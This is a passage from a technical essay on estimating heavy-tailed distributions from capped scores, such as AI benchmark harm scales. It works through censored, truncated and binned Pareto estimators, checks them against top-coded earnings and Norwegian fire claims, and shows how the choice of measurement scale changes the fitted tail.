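Many scales record only whole numbers or bands, so even an uncapped score isn't exact. On a 10-point harm scale, for example, a 7 might mean a latent value between 7 and 8, and a 10 might mean 10 or more. If the threshold is 5 and the true γ is 0.5, an analyst who corrects for the ceiling but treats the lower scores as exact will estimate γ at about 0.43, because every uncapped score is a little below its latent value.

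The remedy is to give each score the probability of its band. For a band from a to b this is

(u/a)^(1/γ) − (u/b)^(1/γ),

and for the top score it remains (u/M)^(1/γ). Virkar and Clauset (2014), in *Power-Law Distributions in Binned Empirical Data*, construct the likelihood in this way, with a top band that extends to infinity. (Their exponent α describes the density and equals 1 + 1/γ.) The capped score is then simply the last band, and the threshold has to sit on a band's lower edge.

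For most grids a computer has to find the maximum, but bands that each span the same ratio allow a formula. Suppose each band is twice as wide as the one below: 10 to 20, 20 to 40, 40 to 80, and 80 or more. Let B be the total number of band edges above the threshold that the exceedances have passed. Then

γ̂ = log 2 / log(1 + r/B).

If the four bands hold 192, 48, 12 and 4 scores, then B = 48 + 2 × 12 + 3 × 4 = 84 and r = 252, so γ̂ = log 2/log 4 = 0.50. Virkar and Clauset's formula uses n instead of r, which makes no practical difference here because only four scores are capped. If the scale stopped at 20, the top band would hold 64 scores, and their formula would give 0.43, while the censored formula would still give 0.50.

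By Virkar and Clauset's standard error formula, with γ = 0.5, doubling bands make the estimate only 8% less precise than exact values would, but tenfold bands more than double the standard error. Virkar and Clauset also tested the common shortcut of fitting a straight line to a histogram on logarithmic axes. In samples of 10,000 from a known power law, the likelihood method was accurate, while the fitted lines were biased, sometimes by a large amount.

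### Trimmed and winsorized estimators

Poudyal and Brazauskas propose two further estimators that limit the influence of suspect scores. The trimmed estimator removes a chosen fraction b of the exceedances from the top and averages the log excesses of the rest. The winsorized estimator keeps the top scores but lowers them to the highest score outside that fraction. In both cases b has to be at least the capped share. (Both can also treat a fraction at the bottom, which changes little.) With T and W for the two averages, the estimates are

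γ̂ = T(1 − b)/(1 − b + b·log b) and γ̂ = W/(1 − b).

Trimming resembles the mistake of dropping capped scores, but the analyst corrects for the number of scores removed. In the example with 200 exceedances, the 150 uncapped scores have an average log excess of 0.269. With b = 0.25, the trimmed formula gives a corrected estimate of 0.50.

Both methods lose some precision when b is larger than the capped share. Poudyal and Brazauskas find that, with 5% of exceedances capped and b at 10%, the winsorized estimator is 95% as efficient as maximum likelihood and the trimmed one 89%, where efficiency is the ratio of the maximum likelihood variance to the estimator's variance. At b = 25%, the figures fall to 79% and 70%.

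The winsorized formula is the censored estimator with a lower ceiling. Capping a scale therefore already winsorizes the scores at its maximum, and the analyst can still choose how far down to move the cut. Moving it down helps if the scores just below the maximum are unreliable. For example, if a grader squeezes very different outputs into the 90s of a 100-point scale, the analyst can treat every score from 90 up as "at least 90" and lose only the precision that those scores would have added.

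Moving the cut doesn't help much with scores that are wrongly at the maximum. If a faulty grader gives the maximum score to ten randomly chosen outputs from the 150 uncapped ones in the example, the censored estimate rises from 0.50 to about 0.57 and the one-in-1,000 level rises from 32u to 50u. Winsorizing the top 35% still gives an estimate of 0.56. These errors inflate the count of extreme outputs, so the evaluator has to find them by checking the capped outputs.

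### When capped scores are missing

All these methods require the number of capped exceedances. If someone has deleted the capped scores without counting them, the data are truncated and need a different likelihood. Aban, Meerschaert and Panorska (2006), in *Parameter Estimation for the Truncated Pareto Distribution*, divide each score's density by the probability of falling below the limit. When u and M are known, the estimate is the γ that solves

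average log excess = γ − L·π/(1 − π), with π = (u/M)^(1/γ).

The ordinary estimate tends to the right-hand side when an analyst drops capped scores, so the truncated fit finds the index that would produce the biased average. For the 150 uncapped scores in the example, the average of 0.269 again gives γ = 0.50.

However, the estimate is much less precise when the number of capped runs is unknown. Their variance formula gives a standard error of 0.107 for these 150 scores, compared with 0.041 when the evaluator also knows that 50 more reached the ceiling. Without that count, the interval for the one-in-1,000 level widens from 18u–55u to about 7u–135u. A benchmark report could prevent most of this loss by giving only the number of capped runs.

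Aban and colleagues prove that the equation has a solution only if the average log excess is below L/2, half the log distance from threshold to ceiling. This condition matters if an analyst applies the truncated likelihood to data that still contain the capped scores. In the example, the average over all 200 exceedances is 0.375 and L/2 is 0.347, so the equation has no solution and the method gives no estimate. Under an exact power law, the same failure occurs in large samples whenever more than about 20% of exceedances are capped.

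Below 20% the error is harder to notice because the method still returns a number. With a tenth of the exceedances capped and a true index of 0.5, the truncated fit gives about 0.85. The pile-up at M makes scores appear to thin out slowly, and the fit then adds a correction as if further scores were missing. The estimated one-in-1,000 level is about 365u, more than eleven times the true 31.6u.

The opposite mistake, using the censored estimator on truncated data, produces no warning. Because the file contains no capped scores, r equals n and the formula reduces to the ordinary average (0.27 in the example), which leaves the estimate uncorrected.

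The choice between the two models can matter as much in real data. Beirlant, Fraga Alves and Gomes (2015) discuss 124 earthquakes that each killed at least 1,000 people in *Tail fitting for truncated and non-truncated Pareto-type distributions*. The ordinary estimate of γ from the 21 deadliest earthquakes is 1.1, and the truncated estimate is 2.3. Aban and colleagues prove that the truncated fit always gives a heavier tail than the ordinary fit.

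A truncated GPD has the same weakness as the censored one. *Fitting tails affected by truncation* (Beirlant, Fraga Alves and Reynkens, 2017) reports simulations of 1,000 samples of 500 observations for each of several distributions and cut-off points. For Pareto data, the truncated GPD's shape estimate had slightly less bias than the truncated Pareto estimate but considerably more variance. The shape estimate from the ordinary GPD, which ignores the cut-off, moved towards −1 as the threshold approached the largest observation.

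Even with the right index, a truncated model can estimate the wrong quantity for extremes. Aban and colleagues fitted the 100 wettest days at Tombstone, Arizona, between 1893 and 2001 and estimated the precipitation that one wet day in 1,000 exceeds. The ordinary Pareto fit gave 71.4 mm. The truncated fit gave 65.5 mm, because it assigns no probability to values above the record of 76.2 mm. Extending the truncated fit's power law past that limit gave 92.8 mm. The 65.5 mm estimate is right if the weather itself cannot exceed the limit, but if the limit only hides larger values, the right estimate is 92.8 mm. A benchmark's maximum limits what the scale can record, so an evaluator who wants latent values has to use the extended power law, without an upper bound at M.

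## Can data below a ceiling reveal the tail above it?

If the tail is an exact power law above the threshold u, the censored estimator converges to the true index γ for any capped share below one. This appears to contradict Einmahl and colleagues, who proved general results for the same estimator. They call a heavy-tailed variable under bounded ceilings "completely censored" and say that estimation is then impossible. A benchmark with a fixed maximum is the simplest case of a bounded ceiling.

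Both statements are correct because they start from different assumptions. An exact power law has the same index at every level, so the scores between u and M determine γ, and γ determines the tail above M. Einmahl and colleagues assume only that the tail approaches a power law as the level rises without limit, so the distribution can have any shape up to any finite level. For example, latent values could follow a power law with index 0.5 up to M and one with index 1 above it. The tail index, as extreme value theory defines it, would then be 1, but it could not be estimated from scores capped at M, however many there were.

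### A threshold that has to keep rising

This weak assumption is enough for the theory because the threshold rises as the sample grows. The number of exceedances increases without limit, but their share of the sample falls to zero. The threshold therefore eventually passes any fixed level, and the power-law approximation becomes arbitrarily accurate.

A fixed ceiling stops this process, because once the threshold reaches M, every exceedance is capped and the estimate is undefined. More data can make the random error as small as the evaluator wants, but they can't reduce the error from assuming a power law between u and M. They also give no information about whether the power law continues above M.

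Einmahl and colleagues allow three combinations of latent values and ceilings:

- Both are heavy-tailed, with indices that may differ.
- Both have a finite upper end, and it is the same for both.
- Both have exponential-like tails with no upper end.

In each of these cases, the ceilings reach as far as the latent values do, so some observations are uncapped at every level. In the heavy-tailed case, the uncapped share of the largest observations approaches γ_C/(γ + γ_C), where γ is the tail index of the latent values and γ_C is that of the ceilings. If the two indices are equal, half of the extreme observations are uncapped however high the threshold is. Of the remaining combinations, heavy-tailed ceilings over bounded latent values cause almost no censoring, while bounded ceilings over heavy-tailed latent values make it impossible to estimate the tail from the data.

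### Why varying ceilings can help

Suppose half of the outputs face a ceiling of 2u, the other half face a ceiling of 20u, and γ = 0.5. The lower ceiling caps 25% of the values above u in its half, and the higher ceiling caps 0.25% in its half. If an output's ceiling is independent of its latent value, the second half shows how quickly latent values become rarer between 2u and 20u in the whole population. The Kaplan–Meier method combines the two halves by using, at each level, only the outputs with recorded values at or above that level.

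Above 20u, the evaluator again cannot observe the tail. Bladt and Rodionov state that, in general, the Kaplan–Meier estimate converges to the latent distribution only below the highest level an observation can reach. Varying the ceilings raises this limit but removes it only if the ceilings themselves have no upper bound.

That condition is hard to meet. In the Australian AIDS data, Einmahl and colleagues estimate that 28% of the longest survival times are uncensored, that the tail index is 0.14, and that one man in 1,000 survives for more than about 25 years. But doctors first described AIDS in 1981 and observation of these patients ended in 1991, so nobody can have been followed for even half that long. Necir, Guesmia and Meraghni (2026), in *Weighted and Truncated Tail Index Estimation under Random Censoring*, state that the assumption of heavy-tailed ceilings excludes fixed study horizons.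 An uncensored share that looks stable over a range of thresholds doesn't make the assumption hold, and they regard applications outside it as exploratory.

Insurance has the same gap between theory and practice. Although policy limits are fixed values, the formal treatment by Albrecher and Beirlant assumes that they follow a Pareto-type distribution. The formula for the estimate is the same either way, but the theorem that justifies it when the tail is only approximately Pareto requires that assumption.

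Medical statisticians face a fixed ceiling when a study ends too early. In *Non-parametric cure rate estimation under insufficient follow-up using extremes*, Escobar-Bach and Van Keilegom (2018) estimate the share of patients who will never have the event under study, such as a relapse. The standard estimate counts patients as cured if their event would have come after follow-up ended. Escobar-Bach and Van Keilegom correct this by comparing the estimated distribution at three times, the last being the end of follow-up, and extending the pattern as a power law. By their formula, the correction is exact if the tail is an exact power law from the first of those times onward. For other tails, the estimate generally approaches a wrong value as the sample grows, and only longer follow-up brings that value closer to the truth.

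Even this method requires an assumption about the type of tail. Escobar-Bach and Van Keilegom exclude exponential-like tails because the scaling those tails require depends on survival times beyond the end of follow-up. For tails with an upper endpoint, they need to know where that endpoint is. *Testing for sufficient follow-up in censored survival data by using extremes* (2023) likewise says that when follow-up is too short, the data contain too little information about the right tail.

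### The 5% advice

Beirlant and Guillou (2001), in *Pareto Index Estimation Under Moderate Right Censoring*, adapted the Hill estimator to insurance claims that stop at the sum insured. Tao and Peng (2010), in *Strong Convergence Bound of the Pareto Index Estimator under Right Censoring*, write out the formula. With n exceedances, of which r are uncapped, it is

γ̂ = [sum of the uncapped log excesses + (n − r)·log(x_max/u)]/r,

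where x_max is the largest uncapped observation. This is the censored estimator with x_max in place of M. The substitution makes little difference. With 200 exceedances and 50 of them capped at 2u, the largest uncapped score is typically about 1% below the ceiling, which lowers an estimate of 0.50 to about 0.497.

The theory behind the formula covers fewer cases than the formula can be applied to. Tao and Peng prove a bound on how quickly the estimate converges when the tail is only approximately Pareto. Their proof requires capped observations to become a negligible fraction of the exceedances and, as a stricter condition, the number of capped observations to grow slightly more slowly than √n. The threshold must also rise while some exceedances stay uncapped, so the ceiling must rise with the sample size.

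Tao and Peng's bound covers the correction only when so few scores are capped that treating them as exact does little harm, and an analyst could almost do without the correction. Delafosse and Guillou (2002), in *Almost sure convergence of a tail index estimator*, proved that the estimate converges under very general conditions on the number of uncensored observations, but convergence alone doesn't quantify the error in a given sample.

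Beirlant and Guillou advise that censoring "typically cannot exceed 5%" if the method is to be effective. A limit like this would be hard to defend if the tail were exactly Pareto, because doubling the sample would make up for capping half of the exceedances. The advice makes much better sense as protection against a tail that isn't exactly Pareto. With γ = 0.5, a capped share of 5% puts the ceiling at 4.5u, so the analyst can check the power law over a much wider range than with a ceiling at 2u.

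Whether data meet the 5% limit can depend on whether the percentage is taken of the whole sample or only of the exceedances. In a standard set of 1,500 liability claims, policy limits capped 34, or 2.3%, which is well within the limit. Necir and colleagues, using a rule based on the stability of the estimate, choose a threshold with 53 claims above it. Of those, 12 are capped, or 23%, which is far over the limit. Albrecher and Beirlant find that several estimators adapted for censoring give values between 0.5 and 1 for the index of these claims. Extrapolating to the level that one exceedance in 1,000 passes gives 32u with an index of 0.5 and 1,000u with an index of 1.

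Simulations by Necir and colleagues show how the problems caused by an approximate power law and by heavy censoring make each other worse. They drew 2,000 samples of 1,000 observations from several distributions with a tail index of 0.7, and drew the ceilings from heavy-tailed distributions too, as the theory requires. The Burr distribution quickly approaches a power law, while the log-gamma is a power law multiplied by a slowly changing logarithmic factor. The table gives the censored estimator's average result at an automatically chosen threshold.

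| Censored share in the tail | Burr | Log-gamma |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| 50% | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.77 | 1.11 |

The log-gamma estimate is too high even at 30%, and the error more than doubles by 70%. These samples met the theory's first requirement, that both tails be of Pareto type, but a benchmark with a fixed maximum does not.

### Three tails that look alike below the ceiling

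Replacing the Pareto assumption is the easiest way to see how much depends on it. The three latent distributions considered here would all result in 25% of exceedances being capped at a ceiling of M = 2u.

One is the familiar Pareto with γ = 0.5.

Another is an exponential excess over u. To leave 25% above 2u, the share of exceedances above x has to be 4^(−(x − u)/u).

The third is a lognormal, in which the logarithm of the latent value X is normally distributed. It is a natural alternative because multiplying many independent factors tends to produce a lognormal value. Suppose 5% of all outputs exceed a level u. Then 1.25% must exceed 2u. The normal quantiles for these two shares are 1.645 and 2.241, so the standard deviation of log X is 0.693/(2.241 − 1.645), or about 1.16.

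| | Pareto | Lognormal | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of exceedances above 1.3u | 59% | 61% | 66% |
| Share above 2u | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Censored Pareto estimate | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| True tail index | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Level that one exceedance in 1,000 passes | 31.6u | 13.6u | 6.0u |

Below the ceiling, the exponential curve stays within about 7 percentage points of the Pareto curve, and the lognormal stays within about 2. The censored Pareto estimator gives nearly the same index for all three. An evaluator who used it would put the one-in-1,000 level above 30u in all three cases, which is more than five times too high if the tail is exponential.

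The shape of the scores between u and 2u gives some evidence about the tail. When the true distribution is the Pareto, it takes about 330 exceedances for the Pareto's likelihood to exceed this exponential's in 95 samples out of 100. Meeting the same standard against this lognormal takes about 3,000 exceedances, or 60,000 outputs if the threshold is the top 5%. This lognormal was chosen for convenience, and others with a larger standard deviation match the Pareto even more closely below 2u.

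A large enough sample can therefore rule out particular rivals. It can't rule out a tail that changes above M. Let the latent values follow the Pareto exactly up to 2u, and let them continue in one of these ways:

- If the excess over 2u is exponential, and the density has no jump at 2u, the one-in-1,000 level is 7.5u.
- If the power law carries on with γ = 0.5, the level is 31.6u.
- If the index rises to 1 above the ceiling, the level is 500u.
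- If no latent value is greater than 2.1u, the level is below 2.1u.

The recorded scores have the same distribution in all four cases, so no test or estimator can tell the cases apart, however large the sample. Einmahl and colleagues call this situation completely censored. A statistician who reports 31.6u with a narrow confidence interval has measured the index between u and 2u, possibly very well, but has assumed its value above 2u.

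This does not make the assumption unreasonable. Extreme value theory routinely extrapolates beyond the data, and uncapped samples also have a largest observation. But with 200 uncapped exceedances and γ = 0.5, that observation is typically around 14u or more, so the analyst can look for a bend in the tail far above 2u, and another thousand exceedances would extend the range further. On the capped scale, no amount of additional data would let the analyst see the tail's shape above 2u.

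### What is known without a tail model

Without any assumption about the tail, we can use the scores to estimate the latent distribution below M and the share of latent values at or above M. Suppose the 200 exceedances are the top 5% of 4,000 outputs, and 50 are capped. The estimated share of outputs at or above the ceiling is then 1.25%, with a 95% interval of about 0.9% to 1.6%. This interval assumes only that the outputs are an independent random sample.

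The ceiling M is also a lower bound on any level exceeded by a smaller share of outputs than the capped share. If at least 0.9% of outputs reach M, then the level that one output in 1,000 exceeds can't be below M, and neither can the level for one in a million. This bound is less certain for the one-in-100 level, because the interval for the capped share includes values just under 1%. The mean recorded score is also a lower bound on the mean latent value. The data don't give an upper bound on any of these quantities, because an output is recorded as M whether its latent value is just above the ceiling or a thousand times higher.

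When no score is capped, the data give an upper bound on the probability that an output reaches the maximum, M. For example, if none of 3,000 independent outputs reaches M, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that fewer than one output in 1,000 would.

Comparisons between models work the same way. If 2% of one model's outputs and 1% of another's reach the ceiling in large enough samples, the first model reaches that level of harm twice as often. But these rates don't show which model has the worse one-in-10,000 case, because the model with fewer capped scores could have a much heavier tail above M.

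An evaluator can take a middle course between these bare bounds and a full Pareto fit by assuming only a range of tail shapes. In the example with M = 2u, suppose the evaluator assumes that the excess over the ceiling thins out no faster than an exponential matched to the density at M. The one-in-1,000 exceedance is then at least 7.5u, compared with the bare bound of 2u. If the evaluator also assumes that the tail is no heavier than a continuation of the power law seen below M, the level is at most 31.6u. The width of this range reflects uncertainty about the shape of the tail, which the confidence interval from a single fitted model leaves out. The range also depends on an estimate of how quickly scores thin out right at the ceiling, where a benchmark's scoring may be least reliable.

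Information about the capped cases themselves can narrow the range further. Albrecher and Beirlant point out that when a large part of a liability portfolio is censored, insurers don't have to rely on the tail model alone, because claims experts have already estimated the final cost of each open claim. Those estimates can be wrong, but they provide evidence about values above the ceiling that the capped figures can't.

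## Has the correction been checked against uncapped data?

The most direct way to test a tail fitted to capped data is to compare it with the actual values above the cap. Benchmarks don't record those values, but some surveys and insurance files do. The censored Pareto fit predicted them well in a set of Norwegian fire claims, but a simpler Pareto fit substantially underestimated them in American earnings data.

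### Top-coded earnings

Each March, the Census Bureau asks a large sample of US households about the previous year's earnings as part of the Current Population Survey. It caps high earnings in the file it publishes, a practice economists call *top-coding*. It also keeps an internal file with much higher caps, which economists with access can use to check predictions from a model fitted to the public file.

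Many economists don't fit a tail at all. They replace every capped value with 1.3, 1.4 or 1.5 times the cap. Under a Pareto tail, the mean of the values above a cap M is M/(1 − γ), so these multiples amount to assuming a tail index of 0.23, 0.29 or 0.33. Others estimate the index from two counts, the number of people above a threshold u and the number at the cap. The ratio of the two is the capped share π, and since π = (u/M)^(1/γ),

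γ̂ = log(M/u)/log(1/π).

In a draft of *Using the Pareto Distribution to Improve Estimates of Topcoded Earnings*, Armour, Burkhauser and Larrimore (2013) compared both methods with the internal file. They set the threshold for the two-count fit at the 80th percentile and looked at the mean earnings of the top 5%. The two methods gave similar answers, and from 1993 on both were below the internal figure. That figure is a lower bound, because earnings above the internal cap are counted as equal to the cap, so the public-file estimates for those years were too low. Before 1993, when the internal caps were lower, the Pareto fit was slightly above the bound in some years, which doesn't show whether it was right.

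The shortfall was large for the capped earners themselves. In the draft's own series, which combines internal earnings with Pareto estimates for people at the internal cap, the average capped earner in the 2003 survey made about $470,000, more than twice the public cap of $200,000. A Pareto tail with a mean more than twice the cap has an index above 0.5, compared with 0.29 when the mean is 1.4 times the cap. The published version, *Using the Pareto Distribution to Improve Estimates of Topcoded Earnings* (Armour, Burkhauser and Larrimore, 2016), also concludes that earlier methods systematically understate top earnings.

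The draft suggests two reasons for the failure. Earnings may not follow a power law as far down as the 80th percentile, and two counts may measure the index poorly. The second reason can't explain much. If 5% of exceedances are capped and the tail is exactly Pareto, the two-count estimate has a standard error about 40% larger than the censored likelihood's. With 10,000 exceedances, that is an error of 1.5% instead of 1%, while the index is wrong by almost half. The shape of the distribution must therefore be the main cause.

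Armour and colleagues tried the usual remedy for a poor fit, raising the threshold to the 85th, 90th and 95th percentiles of the public file, but the estimated mean of the top 5% generally fell further, which made the estimate worse. Below the public cap, the tail of earnings seemed to get thinner at higher thresholds, but earnings above the cap were more extreme than the fit predicted, so this is a real example of a tail that gets heavier where the data stop.

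The study tests the censored likelihood only indirectly. Armour and colleagues applied that estimator to the internal file, with a threshold at the 99th percentile, to fill in the earnings above the internal cap, so their improved series differs from the older ones in estimator, threshold and ceiling. On the public file, the censored likelihood would probably have failed too, since it also extrapolates from the earnings below the cap.

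The power law fit better with the internal file. Across thresholds at the 95th, 97th, 98th and 99th percentiles, the largest and smallest Pareto parameters differed by 16% on average. A difference of that size still matters for extreme quantiles. One exceedance in 1,000 is above 32 times the threshold u if the index is 0.50, but above 55 times u if it is 0.58.

Armour and colleagues then compared their series with a study of Social Security records by Kopczuk, Saez and Song. Both studies measured inequality among workers in commerce and industry with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone earns the same and 1 when one person earns everything. The trends largely matched from the 1960s on, apart from jumps around a tax reform in 1986 and a change in survey methods in 1993. If the total earnings of a small group of top earners stay the same, the way those earnings are divided within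 the group has almost no effect on the Gini coefficient. The match therefore supports the fitted mean above the cap but provides little evidence about the earnings of the one-in-1,000 earner.

### Fire claims with an artificial cap

Poudyal and Brazauskas tested the censored likelihood on losses that had no policy limit. They used the 142 Norwegian fire losses of 1975 that exceeded 500,000 kroner, the largest of which was 52.6 million. They fitted a Pareto tail with and without an imposed cap of 7 million, which hid the size of seven losses, or 4.9%.

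The estimated tail index is 0.82 from the uncapped losses and 0.83 from the capped ones. The capped fit also predicts the hidden losses well. It predicts that 3.9 of the 142 losses exceed 10 million kroner and 1.7 exceed 20 million. Four or five actually exceeded 10 million, and one or two exceeded 20 million.

They also priced an insurance contract that covers the part of a loss between 7 and 35 million kroner, which lies entirely above the cap. The expected payment per loss is 382,000 kroner under the uncapped fit and 401,000 under the capped fit, which is 5% higher. The difference is small compared with the sampling error, since the 90% interval for the capped fit is 225,000 to 714,000.

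However, only seven losses are capped, so the correction makes little difference. Based on the published estimate, counting those losses as exact would have given an index of 0.79, which is also within one standard error (0.07) of the uncapped estimate. Leaving them out would have given 0.70. The check is weak evidence for the correction because the uncorrected estimate passes it too.

A comparison with lower caps is more informative. Poudyal and Brazauskas capped the top 10% of losses at 3.3 million kroner, then the top 15% at 2.5 million, and also grouped some of the smallest losses together. The censored likelihood gave index estimates of 0.82 and 0.83. With 15% capped, treating the capped losses as exact would give only about 0.7. The correction recovers nearly all of that shortfall in the index from losses no more than five times the threshold.

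This result covers only one year of fires in one country. The year was also a favourable case, because Brazauskas had already modelled it with a Pareto distribution and the quantile plot is close to a straight line. Poudyal and Brazauskas expect prices to vary more where the model fits less well. The fire data show that a real tail can continue as a power law well past a cap, but the tail of the earnings data did not follow its fit.

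### Policy limits with no known truth

The standard set of 1,500 US liability claims has real caps, and nobody can check a tail estimate against the uncapped losses. Necir and colleagues applied several estimators to it. The censored Pareto estimator gives an index of 0.668 from the 53 claims above its threshold. Their own estimator, which leaves out a few of the largest claims and reduces the influence of the rest of the upper tail, gives 0.577 from the same 53 claims. Under the first estimate, one in 1,000 claims above the threshold would exceed 101 times the threshold, compared with 54 times under the second.

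The two estimates differ by less than the standard error of the censored estimate, which is about 0.10 with 41 uncapped claims, so the disagreement is no larger than chance would produce. Other choices affect the result as much as the choice of estimator. The new estimator ranges from 0.470 to 0.662 across three settings of its weighting parameter, and requiring at least 75 claims above the threshold instead of 50 raises its estimate from 0.577 to 0.707. An estimator based on the Nelson–Aalen method, a close relative of Kaplan–Meier, gives 0.773 from 73 claims.

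A plot of the fit against the data shows that the two differ somewhat at the largest losses. The fitted tail puts 2.1% of exceedances above the largest recorded loss, about 2.2 million dollars, while the Nelson–Aalen estimate puts 5% there. Necir and colleagues treat this plot as a description and not a test, because both curves come from the same claims.

These claims also differ from a capped benchmark because each loss has its own policy limit, as Guesmia, Necir and Meraghni (2025) note in *Nelson-Aalen kernel estimator to the tail index of right censored Pareto-type data*. If firms that expect large losses buy higher limits, the caps are related to the latent values and the standard correction is biased. Many papers use this data set as an example, but their results cannot show which estimate is right.

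### Simulations

In a simulation, the researcher chooses the latent distribution and so knows its tail index exactly. The researcher can therefore check the algebra and see how an estimator behaves when the tail is only roughly Pareto, but can't learn from the simulation which kind of tail real scores have.

The table adds the Fréchet distribution and Necir and colleagues' own weighted estimator to their results already given for a true index of 0.7. It lists the average error and, in brackets, the root mean squared error, which also includes random variation. The Fréchet approaches a power law more slowly than the Burr but faster than the log-gamma.

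| Latent distribution | Censored share in the tail | Censored Pareto estimator | Weighted estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burr | 30% | 0.00 (0.11) | −0.09 (0.13) |
| Burr | 70% | +0.07 (0.19) | −0.11 (0.18) |
| Fréchet | 30% | +0.04 (0.12) | −0.06 (0.12) |
| Fréchet | 70% | +0.17 (0.29) | −0.04 (0.17) |
| Log-gamma | 30% | +0.15 (0.20) | +0.05 (0.13) |
| Log-gamma | 70% | +0.41 (0.49) | +0.13 (0.26) |

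The weighted estimator gives lower values than the censored estimator throughout. This makes it more accurate where the censored estimator is far too high but less accurate where the censored estimator is nearly right, so the better choice depends on how the tail departs from a power law.

Simulations in *Penalized bias reduction in extreme value estimation for censored Pareto-type data* also show that when more than half of the tail is censored, the censored Pareto estimator is more biased than estimators built on the Kaplan–Meier curve. The ranking is reversed for the Burr samples of Necir and colleagues. With 70% censored, the Nelson–Aalen estimator is too low by 0.36, about half of the true index, while the censored Pareto estimator is too high by only 0.07. The two studies used different Burr distributions, and in the earlier study the correction to the power law fades much more slowly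 relative to the tail. The Nelson–Aalen estimator again does better for the log-gamma distribution, which also converges slowly.

Necir and colleagues also measured how much each estimate moved when they shifted the threshold by up to 20%. The Nelson–Aalen estimates moved least but had the largest average errors, so an analyst who looks for a flat stretch in the plot could easily settle on a badly wrong value.

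Smoothing the estimator barely reduces its bias when censoring is heavy. Guesmia and colleagues tested this on 2,000 samples from a Burr distribution with a true index of 0.7. With 10% of the tail censored, smoothing reduced the bias of the Nelson–Aalen estimator from 0.089 to 0.066. With 40% censored, the bias was 0.238 without smoothing and 0.237 with it.

All three studies drew the ceilings at random from heavy-tailed distributions, so their figures don't carry over directly to a fixed maximum. Random ceilings pull high values down throughout the sample, and the threshold falls with them. For the log-gamma, the top tenth of recorded values starts at a level that 17% of latent values exceed when 30% of the tail is censored, and 60% exceed when 70% is censored. At 70% censoring, the "tail" therefore includes most of the population, which explains much of the large error in the last row of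 the table.

A fixed maximum doesn't change any value below it, so the analyst can keep the same threshold. Suppose 5% of log-gamma values exceed the threshold. In a very large sample, the censored Pareto estimate is 0.82 without a cap, 0.83 if a fixed cap censors 25% of the values above the threshold, and 0.84 if it censors 70%. The true index is 0.7, so most of the error comes from the threshold, and the cap adds only 0.01 or 0.02. The cap's small effect depends on the distribution continuing smoothly above it, as the simulated log-gamma does by construction.

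### How closely these data resemble benchmark scores

Earnings data are the closest match to capped benchmark scores. One cap applies to everyone in a given year, and the public file shows how many people reached it. The Census Bureau raises the cap only occasionally, so the capped share grows as earnings rise and drops when the cap is raised. In much the same way, the share of benchmark scores at the maximum grows as models improve and drops when developers publish harder tests.

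Like scores from a single benchmark, the fire claims have one known cap, but only because the analysts imposed it. The US liability claims have varying limits, so they are more like results pooled from several benchmarks with different maximums. If evaluators give the harder benchmarks to the stronger models, those maximums are related to the latent values too.

Money is easier to model than most scores. It has a natural zero, a dollar above the cap is the same unit as a dollar below it, and the cap doesn't distort the amounts just under it. The survey also covers many thousands of separate earners, whereas there are few leading AI models and many of them share methods and training data. Economists had long fitted Pareto tails to high incomes before they applied them to top-coded files. Even so, the fits to the public files were too low.

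The hidden earnings and fire losses were also real amounts recorded elsewhere, whereas no record exists of the scores a benchmark's best systems would have received on a longer scale. An evaluator can still copy the Norwegian test by lowering the cap on recorded scores, refitting the tail and counting the scores above the artificial cap. Success would support the power law only up to the benchmark's real maximum, just as the public earnings file could have supported it only up to that file's cap.

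## On what scale could AI capability or harm have a Pareto tail?

Earnings and fire losses are recorded in dollars or kroner, so the people who fitted tails to them had an obvious scale. AI evaluators have to choose a scale, because they can report the same results as hours, percentages or fitted ability scores. Their choice can turn a heavy tail into a light one or give it an endpoint.

### The same cases on four scales

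Suppose X follows a Pareto distribution above 1, so that P(X > x) = x^(−1/γ). An evaluator could instead report the square of X, its logarithm, or an accuracy, A = 1 − 1/X. All four numbers rank the cases identically. Substitution gives the tails of the square and the accuracy:

P(X² > x) = P(X > √x) = x^(−1/(2γ))

P(A > a) = P(X > 1/(1 − a)) = (1 − a)^(1/γ)

Squaring therefore doubles the tail index to 2γ. The accuracy has a GPD tail with shape −γ and an upper endpoint of 1. The logarithm has shape 0 because its excesses are exponential. The table uses γ = 0.5.

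| | X | X² | log X | 1 − 1/X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Level that one case in 100 exceeds | 10 | 100 | 2.3 | 0.90 |
| Level that one case in 10,000 exceeds | 100 | 10,000 | 4.6 | 0.99 |

Even the existence of a mean depends on the scale. X has a mean of 2, while the mean of X² is infinite.

The same thing happens when the power law is only approximate. Wadsworth, Tawn and Jonathan (2010), in *Accounting for choice of measurement scale in extreme value modeling*, prove that raising a heavy-tailed variable to a power λ multiplies its shape parameter by λ. If the shape parameter is zero or negative, raising the variable to a power doesn't change its limiting value, but estimates from real samples can still change substantially.

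Wadsworth and colleagues give the example of wave height in the North Sea. A fit to weekly maxima gave a shape of −0.12, which implies a highest possible wave. A fit to the squared heights gave 0.11, which implies no maximum. The squared scale is physically meaningful because the drag force on an offshore platform is proportional to the square of wave height. The height expected once in 100 years was 14.7 metres from the first fit and 16.3 metres from the second, after converting back. By their theorem, at least one of the two shapes must differ from the limiting shape, yet both 95% intervals exclude zero. A confidence interval calculated on one scale does not show that another scale would lead to a different answer. They therefore estimate the power used to transform the data together with the tail, so that uncertainty about the scale widens the final interval.

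The Pareto estimator avoids this inconsistency. Raising all scores to a power λ multiplies every log excess by λ, including the capped ones, so the estimated index becomes λγ̂ and the estimated extreme quantile is exactly the original estimate raised to λ. Evaluators who use this estimator still have to justify where the scale puts zero, whereas with the GPD they have to justify the spacing between scores.

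### Which capability measures have meaningful ratios?

A Pareto tail describes ratios between values. If a quarter of the values above a threshold are more than double the threshold, then a quarter of those are more than four times the threshold. This is informative only if doubling means the same thing everywhere on the scale.

Hours of work, dollars and numbers of machines broken into all have a true zero and meaningful ratios. *Dimensional Analysis in Statistical Modelling* (2020) points out that a power transformation changes the units as well as the numbers. The resulting quantities, such as squared dollars, usually have no obvious use.

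A better system has a lower cost per success, so a tail of capability would have to be in successes per dollar. Taking a reciprocal can create a heavy tail by itself. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* shows that if a quantity has a positive density at zero, the density of its reciprocal falls as 1/x², which means a tail index of 1 whatever the rest of the distribution looks like. Successes per dollar would therefore have an infinite mean if costs could come arbitrarily close to zero. In practice every attempt costs something, so successes per dollar have an upper limit.

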